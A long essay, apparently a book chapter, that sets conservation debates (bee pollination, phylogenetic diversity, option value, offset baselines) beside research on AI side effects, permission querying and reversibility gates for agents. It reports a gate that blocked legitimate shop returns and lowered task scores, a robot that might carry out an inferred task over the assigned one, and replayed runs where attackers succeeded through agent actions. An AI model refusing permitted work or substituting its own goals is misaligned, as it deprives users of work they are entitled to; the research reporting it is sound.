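Counting visits is only a proxy for pollination, since some bees leave more pollen per visit than others. Kleijn and colleagues checked this proxy on four crops and found a strong correlation (0.87) between visits and total pollination. Some correlation was likely because they had calculated total pollination partly from the visits, but differences in pollen per visit mattered much less than the number of visits.

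Three years later, Winfree, who co-wrote that paper, led a study that reached a very different conclusion. In *Species turnover promotes the importance of bee diversity for crop pollination*, Winfree, Reilly and colleagues (2018) studied 48 commercial fields of watermelon, blueberry and cranberry in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They netted wild bees on the crops and counted the pollen grains that each type of bee left on experimental flowers. For each set of fields, they then looked for the smallest group of species that could give every field at least half the average pollination.

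| Fields | Minimum pollination at every field | Bee species needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the average | 5.5 |
| 48, all three crops | 50% of the average | 55 |
| 48, all three crops | 75% of the average | 79 |

The number of species needed rises because different fields have different bees. A few species were dominant here too, which reduced the number, but at most scales their dominance mattered less than the turnover of species between fields. The 79 species were most of those the team observed.

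The two studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Kleijn and colleagues added up visits across fields and calculated each species' share, while Winfree and colleagues required enough pollination at every field. Suppose a common bee makes 100 visits to the crop on each of nine farms and none on a tenth, where a scarce bee makes 60. The common bee makes 94% of all visits in the district, but the tenth farmer's crop fails without the scarce one. Winfree and colleagues prefer their approach because each farmer needs a pollinated crop, and that seems right for judging a service to people.

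An AI designer has to make the same choice. An agent that wipes out the scarce bee receives only 6% of the maximum penalty if the penalty depends on total pollination in the district, but the maximum penalty if it depends on the worst-affected farm.

Winfree and colleagues' result greatly strengthens the case for protecting bees that visit crops, but it gives no reason to protect other bees. *The value of pollinator species diversity* (Kremen 2018), a commentary on the study, cites an estimate that 12% of the world's 20,000 bee species contribute to crop pollination, which leaves about 17,600 species that do not.

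Defenders of the ecosystem services argument reply that a bee species that contributes little to crop pollination today may be needed after a drought or a change of crop. Kleijn and colleagues partly agree, because most species in their data made large contributions only in particular years or places. But they point out that many bees prefer other plants and may be unable to raise young on crop pollen. Those bees would not replace a lost crop pollinator even if conditions changed.

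Some critics make a similar argument about services in general. They say most services need only some group of species that can do the job, not a whole ecosystem. For instance, either forty native species or one sown grass can hold soil on a slope. These critics want conservationists to separate the services that survive a loss of species from those that don't, which is much easier than working out what each rare species contributes. They also warn that managers who justify wild places by their services may come under pressure to manage those places for services.

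Sometimes the replacement is managed rather than wild. *Valuing Insect Pollination Services to Safeguard Crop Pollination in South Africa* notes that people use the value of pollination to justify either conserving insects or investing in managed honey bees. If the robot takes the East route and destroys the bumblebee, the farmer could rent honey bee hives. A penalty based on lost pollination would then fall to zero, and only the cost of the hives would remain.

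Kleijn and colleagues think arguments from ecosystem services can motivate people who would otherwise do nothing. But their data show that crop pollination doesn't justify protecting most bee species, so they conclude that moral arguments must, just as moral arguments support preserving art and historical buildings. The data don't show whether moral arguments would persuade more people.

### Twenty targets

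The same disagreement arose in international policy in 2010, when the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a global treaty, were choosing 20 targets for the next decade. Charles Perrings and colleagues argued in *Science* that the targets should address the 20 most serious threats to critical ecosystem services. Members would then decide how much biodiversity to protect, and which parts, based on which services mattered. Perrings and colleagues thought this would base the targets on people's real interests.

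Faith (2011) replied in *Higher-Level Targets for Ecosystem Services and Biodiversity Should Focus on Regional Capacity* that people also have an interest in benefits nobody has discovered yet, which economists call option value. A list of critical services can contain only those someone already considers critical.

Faith also cites evidence that areas chosen for their services don't represent biodiversity well. Papua New Guinea has an extensive network of areas protected for services such as traditional hunting and subsistence farming, but the network covers the country's biodiversity poorly. A global study found that regions selected for their services could leave many species poorly represented.

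Still, Faith wants planners to count the value of services, because doing so lowers the net cost of conservation. Suppose protecting a forest means giving up timber worth $100 a hectare, but the standing forest provides $70 worth of clean water and flood protection. Society gives up only $30 a hectare to keep the forest's species. The planner still needs separate information about which species live there, since the $70 would be the same if the forest were full of common trees.

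Protecting services in each place can even harm biodiversity across a region. A forest keeps most of its services and some of its species if loggers take only a few trees. But a region that needs a fixed amount of timber must then open more forest to logging. Faith notes that clearing one place completely is sometimes better for the region as a whole, much as high-yield farming was for birds in Ghana.

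The Convention adopted targets for services as well as for habitats and protected areas. Perrings and colleagues reasonably argued that a target needs a reason people will act on. But the evidence from Papua New Guinea and from crop-visiting bees suggests that targets based only on services would have left out many species.

### Reading preferences from a room

A designer could give an agent a list of things people value, like the one Perrings and colleagues would give governments. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked for a way to avoid writing the list. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot entering a room can learn something about what they want from the state of the room. AIhub, a website about AI research, gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody has to tell a visitor to leave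 it standing, because it obviously took someone a lot of effort to build.

Lindner and colleagues note that impact penalties rely on the same assumption. But a penalty on all change also discourages improvements, whereas a robot that infers preferences can try to distinguish changes people would welcome from those they wouldn't.

The inference works by comparing possible pasts. Suppose Alice has crossed a room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short paths, one of which goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a path at random, and the chance that the vase survives all ten crossings is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. If she does care, the vase is certain to survive. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to the two explanations and then finds the vase intact should assign a 99.9% probability to her caring.

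Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that finds the preferences θ under which the room's present state is most likely:

θ* = argmax ln Σ p(past | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to the present state. The algorithm assumes that Alice usually chooses actions that serve her preferences. The robot then adds the inferred preferences to its task reward, with a weight that the designer must tune, like β in an impact penalty.

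The algorithm gives little weight to carpets in this room, because the room looks the same whether or not Alice walks on them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, a pristine carpet beside a paved path. Footsteps would have marked this carpet, so the robot can infer that people have kept off it.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. They compared it with a penalty on any change from the starting state and with relative reachability.

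| Test | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase near Alice's usual route | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| A toy train that moves by itself | breaks it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | does nothing useful | doesn't pick them | picks them |
| A train that needs a new battery, which the task reward doesn't mention | lets it stop | lets it stop | replaces the battery |
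| A vase far from Alice's route | avoids it | avoids it | breaks it |

When penalized for any change, the robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple test, the basket had started empty and now held two apples, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples picked. In the battery test, a battery was missing and the train still worked, so the algorithm inferred that she wanted the train running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fit both explanations.

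A robot's success at picking apples could also be a problem because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

The far-away vase shows the method's main weakness. Alice would never have walked near it, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore learned nothing about the vase and broke it on the way to its own goal. When the researchers hid Alice's starting point, the robot had to consider more routes, including some that passed the vase, and it left the vase intact. Hiding the starting point happened to help here, but it wouldn't protect something that no plausible route came near.

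These worlds were tiny, and the researchers supplied the list of features the robot could take into account. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots and used neural networks to learn the features. From one snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, the new version learned to balance fairly well. On the running tasks, though, a simpler method aimed only at matching the snapshots often did better. The team tested the new version on side effects only in the original grid worlds, again with a supplied list of features, and it succeeded wherever the original algorithm had.

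Both sets of tests are now mainly of historical interest, because a current language model has already learned that most people dislike broken vases. It hasn't learned what matters to a particular person in a particular place, and the state of the surroundings could still help it infer that. In Qu and colleagues' test folder, for example, someone had taken the trouble to make and keep a backup of the passwords. But someone had also left two trash files there, so an agent can't assume that people want to keep everything they leave in a folder.

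The 2021 paper illustrates the same difficulty with Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot could conclude that Bob likes the mess. The method also assumes that one person arranged the world, but most places result from many people interfering with one another. A meadow between two farms may still be wet because neither owner could afford to drain it.

### What nobody has had to protect

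Shah and colleagues point out that people need oxygen in the atmosphere but did not have to work to keep it there. A robot that learned only from what people had protected would therefore not learn that they need oxygen. The researchers think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems.

Oxygen for ordinary breathing has no market price because nobody has had to buy it. Prices and protective efforts both tend to appear once something is scarce or under threat. A powerful agent could threaten things that have never been under threat before, and neither prices nor past protective efforts would indicate that those things needed protection. This is an inference from the two literatures, and neither has tested it.

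The gaps do differ in other cases. Suppose the bumblebee feeds on dead-nettles in the hedge for a few weeks before the crop flowers. The farmer doesn't know this and cuts back the hedge now and then, so the state of the hedge gives the robot no reason to spare the nettles. A list of services would also omit them unless an ecologist had traced the link, but ecologists can do that without the farmer's help, as Winfree and colleagues did by counting pollen grains. A robot that learns only from what people have done can't discover needs they are unaware of.

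On the other hand, the state of a place can show that people value things a list of services omits. If someone has built a low fence around the orchid, the robot has good evidence that a person wants it there, even though it pollinates nothing and has no market value. Without a fence, the orchid may be like the far-away vase. It has survived in a corner where nobody walks or drives, so its survival gives the robot almost no evidence about whether anyone would mind its loss.

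### Asking which changes people will allow

When an agent lacks evidence about what to preserve, it can ask the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe an agent that changes only the features of its surroundings that a user has explicitly allowed it to change. Their example is a robot sent to turn off a switch in a building with a carpet, boxes and doors. If the robot isn't allowed to touch any of them, it may have to take a long route, or might not reach the switch at all. Asking about every feature would waste the user's time, so the robot carefully chooses which ones to ask about.

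The robot minimises its greatest possible regret, meaning how much worse its plan could turn out than the best plan the user would have allowed. Suppose it can get through in 5 minutes by crossing the carpet, in 8 by moving a box, or in 20 by taking a route that disturbs nothing, and it may ask about only one feature.

| Question | Worst case | Time the robot takes | Best permitted time | Regret |
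|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it cross the carpet? | no, but the box was allowed | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| May it move the box? | no, but the carpet was allowed | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, deals with cases where none of the plans the robot knows to be safe will work. The robot then asks about as few features as it can to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

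This approach handles the far-away vase well. The robot has no permission to break the vase, so it leaves it alone or asks. But this works only if the vase is among the features the robot tracks. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this will dirty the rug. It can't ask permission for an effect it doesn't foresee, so it has to learn from the user's reactions.

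*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a way for a robot to choose when and how to ask a person for feedback. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where earlier answers showed that its predictions were wrong. It can ask the person to approve an action, correct it, choose between two actions or give a demonstration, or it can track where the person looks. It chooses a format by considering how much it is likely to learn, how likely the person is to reply and how much effort the reply would take. From the feedback, it learns a penalty of 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. Breaking a vase counts as mild on a carpet and severe on a hard floor.

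The format of the feedback affects what the robot learns. If a person has to choose between two harmful actions, the method marks the chosen one as acceptable. If a person corrects the robot without saying how bad its action was, the method treats the action as severely harmful. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that people's answers are accurate, which is reasonable for a vase but less so for the dead-nettles, since a farmer who doesn't know that the bumblebee needs them will let the robot dig them up.

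Agents built on language models raise the same questions about files, messages and accounts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used scenarios to study which of their data people would let an agent use, so that a program could predict their answers and interrupt them less. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, finds that companies' agents tend either to ask for permission constantly or to leave the decision to an AI model that the user can't always control. Most commercial agents let users edit or revoke a permission later, but few of the systems in the research literature do.

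Revoking a permission helps only while the agent can still reverse the change. If a farmer sees no use for an orchid species and lets a robot dig up the last plants, the robot has learned the farmer's preference correctly and acted within its permission. The species still goes extinct, and the robot never asked anyone else who might have wanted to keep it.

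## Irreplaceable things and the value of keeping options

Counting the meadow's species, roles and services gives the robot little reason to spare the orchid. Yet many people would call West the worst of the four routes because it destroys the last orchids of their kind, which nobody can bring back.

Morrow (2022), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, argues that the value of ecosystem services can't justify giving rare species priority. Services depend on what lives in each ecosystem, so their value is a reason to keep enough species in each one, whichever species they are.

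### Adding up the branches of a tree

Close relatives tend to share features, so losing a species with many close relatives usually removes fewer unique features. Faith (1992) used this idea to define phylogenetic diversity in *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity*. To calculate it, biologists draw the family tree of a set of species, give each branch a length (often the time it spans) and add up the lengths of all the branches that connect the species to the root.

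Here is an invented tree for the meadow's six plants.

| Branch | Length |
|---|---|
| Root to the ancestor of the grasses and the orchid | 2 |
| Ancestor of the grasses and the orchid to the orchid | 12 |
| Ancestor of the grasses and the orchid to the ancestor of the grasses | 8 |
| Ancestor of the grasses to each of the three grasses | 4 + 4 + 4 |
| Root to the ancestor of the clover and the daisy | 2 |
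| Ancestor of the clover and the daisy to the clover | 12 |
| Ancestor of the clover and the daisy to the daisy | 12 |
| **Total** | **60** |

Losing one grass removes 4 units, and losing a second removes another 4. Losing the third removes 12, because the shared branch of 8 disappears with it. Relative reachability has the opposite pattern, since each further loss adds less to the penalty.

On this tree, losing North removes 8 units of phylogenetic diversity, while losing South or West removes 12, so the orchid counts only as much as the clover. On a tree of all the world's plants, losing South removes nothing, because clover survives elsewhere. Losing West removes the orchid's branch back to its split from its nearest living relative. There are more than 25,000 species of orchid, and this one may have split from another quite recently. If so, that branch is very short, and the orchid adds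 little to phylogenetic diversity even though it is irreplaceable.

The measure also has practical problems. *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history* notes that it often rises and falls with the number of species. When it does, it may give an agency little information beyond a species list. The results also depend on how the evolutionary tree is built. According to *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, different routine methods can produce substantially different rankings of the same groups of species.

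### Weitzman's ark

An agency also has to consider what protection costs. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with too small an ark and worked out a rule for who should board:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is a species' distinctiveness, and U is its direct value to people, who may find it useful or just like it. ΔP is the amount by which protection would raise its chance of survival, and C is the cost of that protection. Noah takes aboard the species with the highest R, then the next highest, until he runs out of room.

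Suppose the orchid has no close relatives, and an agency is choosing between it and a threatened bumblebee.

| Species | D | U | ΔP | Cost | R per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | $10,000 | 0.18 |
| Bumblebee | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | $2,000 | 0.40 |

The bumblebee ranks first, although the orchid has the higher total value and would gain more from protection. If the orchid's cost fell to $4,000, its R would be 0.45 and it would rank first.

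Weitzman also proved that Noah's best plan gives some species full protection, at most one species partial protection, and the rest none. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) recounts his example of two species, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. Noah can raise either chance by one percentage point for the same money, and he should choose the safer species.

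This is because the two species share features. Suppose each has 5 features of its own and they share 10. Helping the safer species adds 0.01 × (5 + 0.99 × 10), or about 0.15 expected features, because the rarer species will probably not survive to preserve the shared ones. Helping the rarer species adds only about 0.05. If they shared no features, both choices would add the same amount. The example assumes equal costs, which may be unrealistic. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, cite evidence on threatened Australian birds that each further reduction in extinction risk costs more as the risk approaches zero.

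Courtois and colleagues report that applications of Weitzman's approach have changed conservation spending, for example in New Zealand. But they think the original formula suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a wild habitat, because it leaves out how species affect one another. Suppose the bumblebee pollinates the orchid, and each point added to the bumblebee's chance of survival adds half a point to the orchid's. If both cost the same to protect and gain equally from protection, the original formula scores the orchid at 9 and the bumblebee at 8. Counting the link raises the bumblebee's score to 8 + 0.5 × 9, or 12.5, which puts it above the orchid.

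Often nobody knows what the links are. Perry (2013), in *The precautionary principle, uncertainty and the Noah's Ark problem*, recommends that agencies in this position minimise their greatest possible regret, the same rule the robot used to choose which feature to ask about. Perry advises them to protect functional diversity or ecosystem resilience instead of ranking species by economic value.

A designer could build an impact penalty from the same terms, multiplying D + U by the fall in a species' worldwide chance of survival. If the orchid had a 30% chance before the robot arrived, the penalty for West would be 9 × 0.3, or 2.7, and the penalties for the other routes would be close to zero. This matches the intuition about West, but the robot could ruin the farmer's crop by taking East with almost no penalty, so the designer would need a second term for local losses. Someone would still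 have to put distinctiveness and usefulness on one scale. *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998) identifies "the fuzziness of the objective function" as the core issue in conservation, and the formula does not remove that fuzziness.

### What waiting is worth

U includes only the value people already see in a species. The orchid may turn out to have value they haven't yet seen, and this possibility gives it option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why a permanent loss deserves extra caution when people expect to learn more, even if they don't dislike risk.

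Suppose the farmer could build a shed on the orchid's corner, which would bring in $30,000 this year and $30,000 next year. By next year a laboratory will know whether the orchid contains a useful drug. There is a 20% chance that it does, in which case the living plants are worth $200,000.

| Plan | Drug found (20%) | No drug (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
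| Never build | $200,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Wait for the result, then decide | $200,000 | $30,000 | $64,000 |

A farmer who compared only the first two plans would build now. Waiting is better because it lets the farmer keep the orchid if it proves valuable and build if it doesn't. The $24,000 difference between waiting and never building is the value of being able to act on the result, which economists call quasi-option value.

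Waiting is not always better. If the chance of a drug were below about 18%, the farmer should build at once. The farmer should also build at once if no laboratory is going to test the plant, because waiting would teach the farmer nothing. And if the farmer could replant the orchid later at no cost, there would be no reason to delay.

### Unknown harms and too many options

Critics, including the philosopher Donald Maier in *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012), object that an unstudied species may bring harm as well as benefits. The orchid, for example, might carry a crop disease rather than yield a drug.

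Defenders can reply that people can still get rid of a species they kept, but can't recover one they destroyed. In the shed example, suppose there is also a 20% chance that the orchid carries a disease, and the chance that it is neither useful nor harmful falls to 60%. If the laboratory finds the disease before it spreads, the farmer clears the corner and builds, so waiting is still worth $64,000. But if the disease would cost $50,000 during the year of waiting, the expected value of waiting drops to $54,000, and building now is better. The reply is therefore convincing for a plant that stays in its corner, but much less so for a fast-spreading weed or a virus.

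Another objection is that option value alone doesn't determine which options to keep. Preserving the orchid also closes an option, since the farmer gives up a year's use of the shed. Morrow agrees that option value is a good reason to protect many kinds of pollinator, because pollination is vital and hard to replace. But when many species could do the same job, each has very little option value. Morrow doubts that the argument applies to most wild herbs, small animals or microbes.

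Not knowing what will prove useful is also a weak reason for keeping everything. Drawing on Maier, Morrow points out that people can often guess which species will be useful, and that many of the most useful, such as crop plants, are in little danger. An unstudied plant is often rare, remote or hard to grow, which makes it an unlikely future food. Any argument that relies on ignorance also weakens as scientists learn more. If they showed that the orchid had no use, this argument would give no reason to save it.

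Conservation agencies can use phylogenetic diversity, the total branch length connecting a set of species on the evolutionary tree, to decide which options to keep. According to *Climate Change Impacts on the Tree of Life*, a set with more phylogenetic diversity should contain a greater variety of features, including some that might be useful later. An agency can then protect the set with the most phylogenetic diversity without guessing what future people will want.

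Mazel and colleagues challenged this in 2018, arguing that phylogenetic diversity is an unreliable guide to functional diversity. In *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* (2019), Owen, Gumbs and colleagues replied that functional traits are only some of the features that matter. This is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test, because nobody can list features that biologists haven't noticed yet. *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation* reports mixed results even for features that biologists can measure. An agency that gives priority to long branches has a clear rule to follow, but there isn't yet strong evidence that the rule keeps the most useful options.

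### A floor instead of a price

If nobody can put a convincing price on the orchid, an agency can instead set a minimum population to protect. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed this kind of rule, called the safe minimum standard, in the 1950s. Under it, society keeps enough of a species or habitat for it to survive, unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high.

A large enough reward can outweigh an impact penalty. A floor that protected the orchid's last population would stop the robot from taking West, however large the reward, and the designer would not have to decide how many points the orchid was worth.

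But a floor has no effect until the agent reaches it. If the rule requires 50 orchids and the meadow has 500, the robot could destroy 450 without breaking the rule, so a designer would probably also want to penalize losses above the floor. Floors can also conflict. If every route would break at least one floor, the robot could not lay the pipe unless someone told it which floor to give up.

The United States faced such a conflict in the 1970s, when its Endangered Species Act halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam to protect a small fish, the snail darter. In 1978 Congress created a committee that could grant exemptions. The law article *Preservation of Species* objects that Congress had set up a complex appeals procedure without stating a policy. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress then exempted it.

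Economists can estimate the cost of keeping a floor, but they can't determine when that cost becomes unacceptable. In *Biodiversity* (1988), resource economists say they can offer a criterion of efficiency but have no theory of what society's value judgements should be.

### What an agent can undo

An agent can often work out whether it could undo an action without knowing much about what people value. This makes reversibility attractive as a safety test, and relative reachability is one attempt to build on it. But reversibility can be a very poor guide to how much an action matters. Burning a match is irreversible but usually trivial, while locking someone in a barn overnight is grave even though anyone can open the door in the morning.

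In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of software agents by whether someone could undo them, and leave severity and permission to other checks. They applied their five classes to 536 tools that agents use to work with files, databases, websites and other services.

| Class | What it means | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Act |
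| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | Never act alone |

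Sending a message to an outsider is in R4 even if the agent can delete it afterwards, because the recipient may already have read it. The labels are still drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched, and most of the others were higher.

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where a gate based on the classes would have paused for confirmation. In 29 runs, they could identify the action through which an attacker had succeeded. The gate would have paused before all 29 of these actions, while a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have paused before 18. In harmless runs, the simpler rule would have paused almost as often as the gate (1,895 times against 1,904). The gate caught the 11 extra actions because it treated visiting a web page as a way for data to leak out.

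The recovery tests show that whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. Merging the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Closing a browser tab was reversible for plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, unless the page had saved the text itself. Labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong in some cases.

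A gate that simply refuses irreversible actions can also block actions people want. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *POLAR*. For each proposed action, it looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action, scores that sequence by its least reversible step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

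Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better at the airline, but most did worse at the shop, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers can legitimately ask for. The score for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gains may not have come from judging reversibility, because in a separate test at the airline, a version of the gate that refused nearly every change improved one model's score about as much as the full version did.

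### When looking removes an option

These gates mostly treat reading as harmless, but reading sometimes removes an option. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether agents notice this, using 60 short stories about time travel. An agent may read some records, then go back once and change the past. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can make a needed change impossible.

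In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that people forget to load onto the van seven times in ten. The agent can go back and load it. It can also look at a photo taken after the van left, but if the photo shows the head still in the hall, the agent can no longer change that. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. But the agent does need to read a notice that says which gate the troupe should go to, so refusing to read anything is also a mistake.

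Zhang calculated the best policy for every story and ran each model 360 times on the 30 stories where the best policy leaves a harmful record unread.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded (best policy: 91%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

When reading had no such drawback, the first four models succeeded 94% of the time, matching the best policy. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet also seemed to understand the rule. After reading a harmful record, they usually gave up the blocked change or, in Sonnet's case, sometimes tried it while saying it would fail. But they didn't apply the rule before reading. In one story, Haiku worked out that acting at once would succeed about 60% of the time and saw that the record could make success impossible, but read it anyway.

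Adding a sentence to the rule saying that reading could make some changes impossible cut these three models' harmful reads by a third to a half. Putting the same warning under every record cut the rates to between 1% and 6%, and in those stories the models still read nearly all the records they needed. Zhang suggests that warnings for real agents might work better attached to each tool than stated once in the general instructions, but did not test this.

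Real tasks rarely come with such a clear rule, but looking can still have unwanted effects. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. The meadow robot may kill a dormant orchid by digging it up to check whether it is alive.

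## Choosing the baseline against which loss is measured

To have an agent undo a change, its designer must specify which state it should return the world to. That choice also determines what counts as a loss. Suppose the meadow was woodland long ago, is flowering grassland today, and will turn to scrub within ten years if nobody mows it. If the baseline is today's grassland, a robot that mows the meadow changes little. If the baseline is the scrub that would otherwise grow, the robot makes a large difference. If the baseline is the old woodland, the robot is keeping the trees from returning.

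### Three baselines in ecology

Ecologists may measure loss against a past or "natural" reference state, the current state, or a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014), in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, call the choice a value judgement, but want facts about existing trends and human pressures to guide it. One of their examples is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, where 74% of the area has turned from salty lake to dry scrubland in recent decades. A conservation project there with a 1960 baseline would look very different from one with a 2000 baseline.

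A recent baseline can hide old losses. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of researchers treats the wildlife of its own early years as normal. If a fish stock shrinks by 30% during each of four successive careers, no researcher sees a fall of more than 30%, but 76% of the fish are gone by the end.

One objection to choosing an older baseline is that no untouched state exists to return to. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) reports that Australia has lost a third of its native vegetation since European settlement. But Aboriginal people had by then been burning the land and hunting there for tens of thousands of years. A baseline at European settlement treats their changes as part of nature and later changes as damage. The meadow has a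 similar problem, since farmers made it.

The objection is a good argument against the idea that nature supplies the baseline, but an agency can still choose a reference state as a goal. The Australian state of Victoria, for example, scores habitat by comparing it with intact sites of the same type, and the comparison can be useful even if people have influenced those sites too.

Today's state is the easiest baseline to use because surveyors can measure it directly, but it can mislead about what a project achieved if the place was already changing. Bull and colleagues point out that a project can seem to succeed because wildlife was recovering anyway, while one that slows a steep decline can seem to fail. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the project corrects both mistakes, but nobody can observe that counterfactual.

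### How a forecast of loss can license loss

In conservation, offsetting means compensating for damage in one place with gains in another. Good practice requires a developer to avoid damage where possible, reduce what remains, repair what it can on the site, and offset only the rest. The usual aim is "no net loss" of biodiversity.

Some offsets restore damaged habitat. Others protect habitat that already exists, on the grounds that it would otherwise have disappeared. Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, give the formula for this second kind:

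gain = (chance of loss without the offset − chance of loss with it) × area

Suppose a developer wants to clear 40 hectares of forest and offers to protect 100 hectares elsewhere. If 40% of the protected forest would otherwise have been cleared, and protection removes the risk entirely, the gain is 40 hectares, which matches the damage. If only 5% would have been cleared, the gain is 5 hectares and the net loss is 35.

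| Hectares of forest across both sites | 40 were at risk | Only 5 were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 140 | 140 |
| Later, with no development and no offset | 100 | 135 |
| Later, with both | 100 | 100 |
| Net loss against the counterfactual | 0 | 35 |
| Net loss against today | 40 | 40 |

The region ends up with 100 hectares in both cases. Whether the deal counts as "no net loss" depends on the second row, which is a forecast nobody can check afterwards. Even if the forecast is right, the region will have 40 hectares less forest than it has today.

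Developers have reasons to make that forecast pessimistic. A high estimate of the risk at the protected site increases their credit. Pannell Discussions' *437. Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline* (2025) adds that they gain by claiming that the land they want to clear was degrading quickly, because then they have less damage to make up for. People who care about a habitat can also overestimate the risk of loss, but honestly. Maseyk and colleagues suggest that fear of losing a threatened species can have this effect.

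The forecast can also double count losses. If the law would have required anyone who cleared the protected site to offset the loss, that loss would have been compensated anyway, so preventing it gains nothing. Protection may also just move the clearing elsewhere.

Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, worked out the rates of decline implied by Australian offset policies, few of which stated a rate openly. The implied rates reached 4.2% a year and were on average more than five times steeper than recent losses of vegetation. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the assumed decline was in the condition of the vegetation, not its area. But condition would have had to worsen very fast to explain the difference, and the policies that treated condition separately did not assume such a rapid decline.

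A difference of a few percentage points in the annual rate of loss compounds over time. A forest that loses 4.2% a year shrinks by about 58% over 20 years, so a developer could claim to make up for clearing 40 hectares by protecting about 69. At 1% a year, the forest shrinks by only about 18%, and the developer would have to protect about 220 hectares. When Maseyk and colleagues measured forest loss across Australia between 2005 and 2014, no local government area averaged as much as 1% a year.

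Bull and colleagues used a simple model to show how much the assessment of a single scheme depends on the baseline. In the model, every development comes with an offset that immediately creates as much biodiversity as the development destroys.

| Existing trend in biodiversity | Compared with today | Compared with no development | Compared with development and no offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | net loss | net gain | net gain |
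| Stable | no net loss | no net loss | net gain |
| Rising | net gain | net loss | net gain |

The last column contains only gains, because almost any effort is better than none. A government that used this comparison could call every offset scheme a success.

One response is to ask for a net gain instead of no net loss. Pannell Discussions mentions that South Australia aims for offsets worth 10% more than the damage. This helps if the forecast is sound, but it does little to correct a bad one. In the forest example, the developer would protect 110 hectares instead of 100. With only 5% at risk, the net loss would fall from 35 hectares to 34.5.

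A fixed baseline is a stronger remedy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends judging offsets by whether there is as much biodiversity afterwards as before. Maron, von Hase and colleagues report in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future* that England, South Africa and Australia's Northern Territory already require this. Developers there get no credit for saving a forest they predict would otherwise be lost, even if the prediction is right.

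### What offsets have delivered

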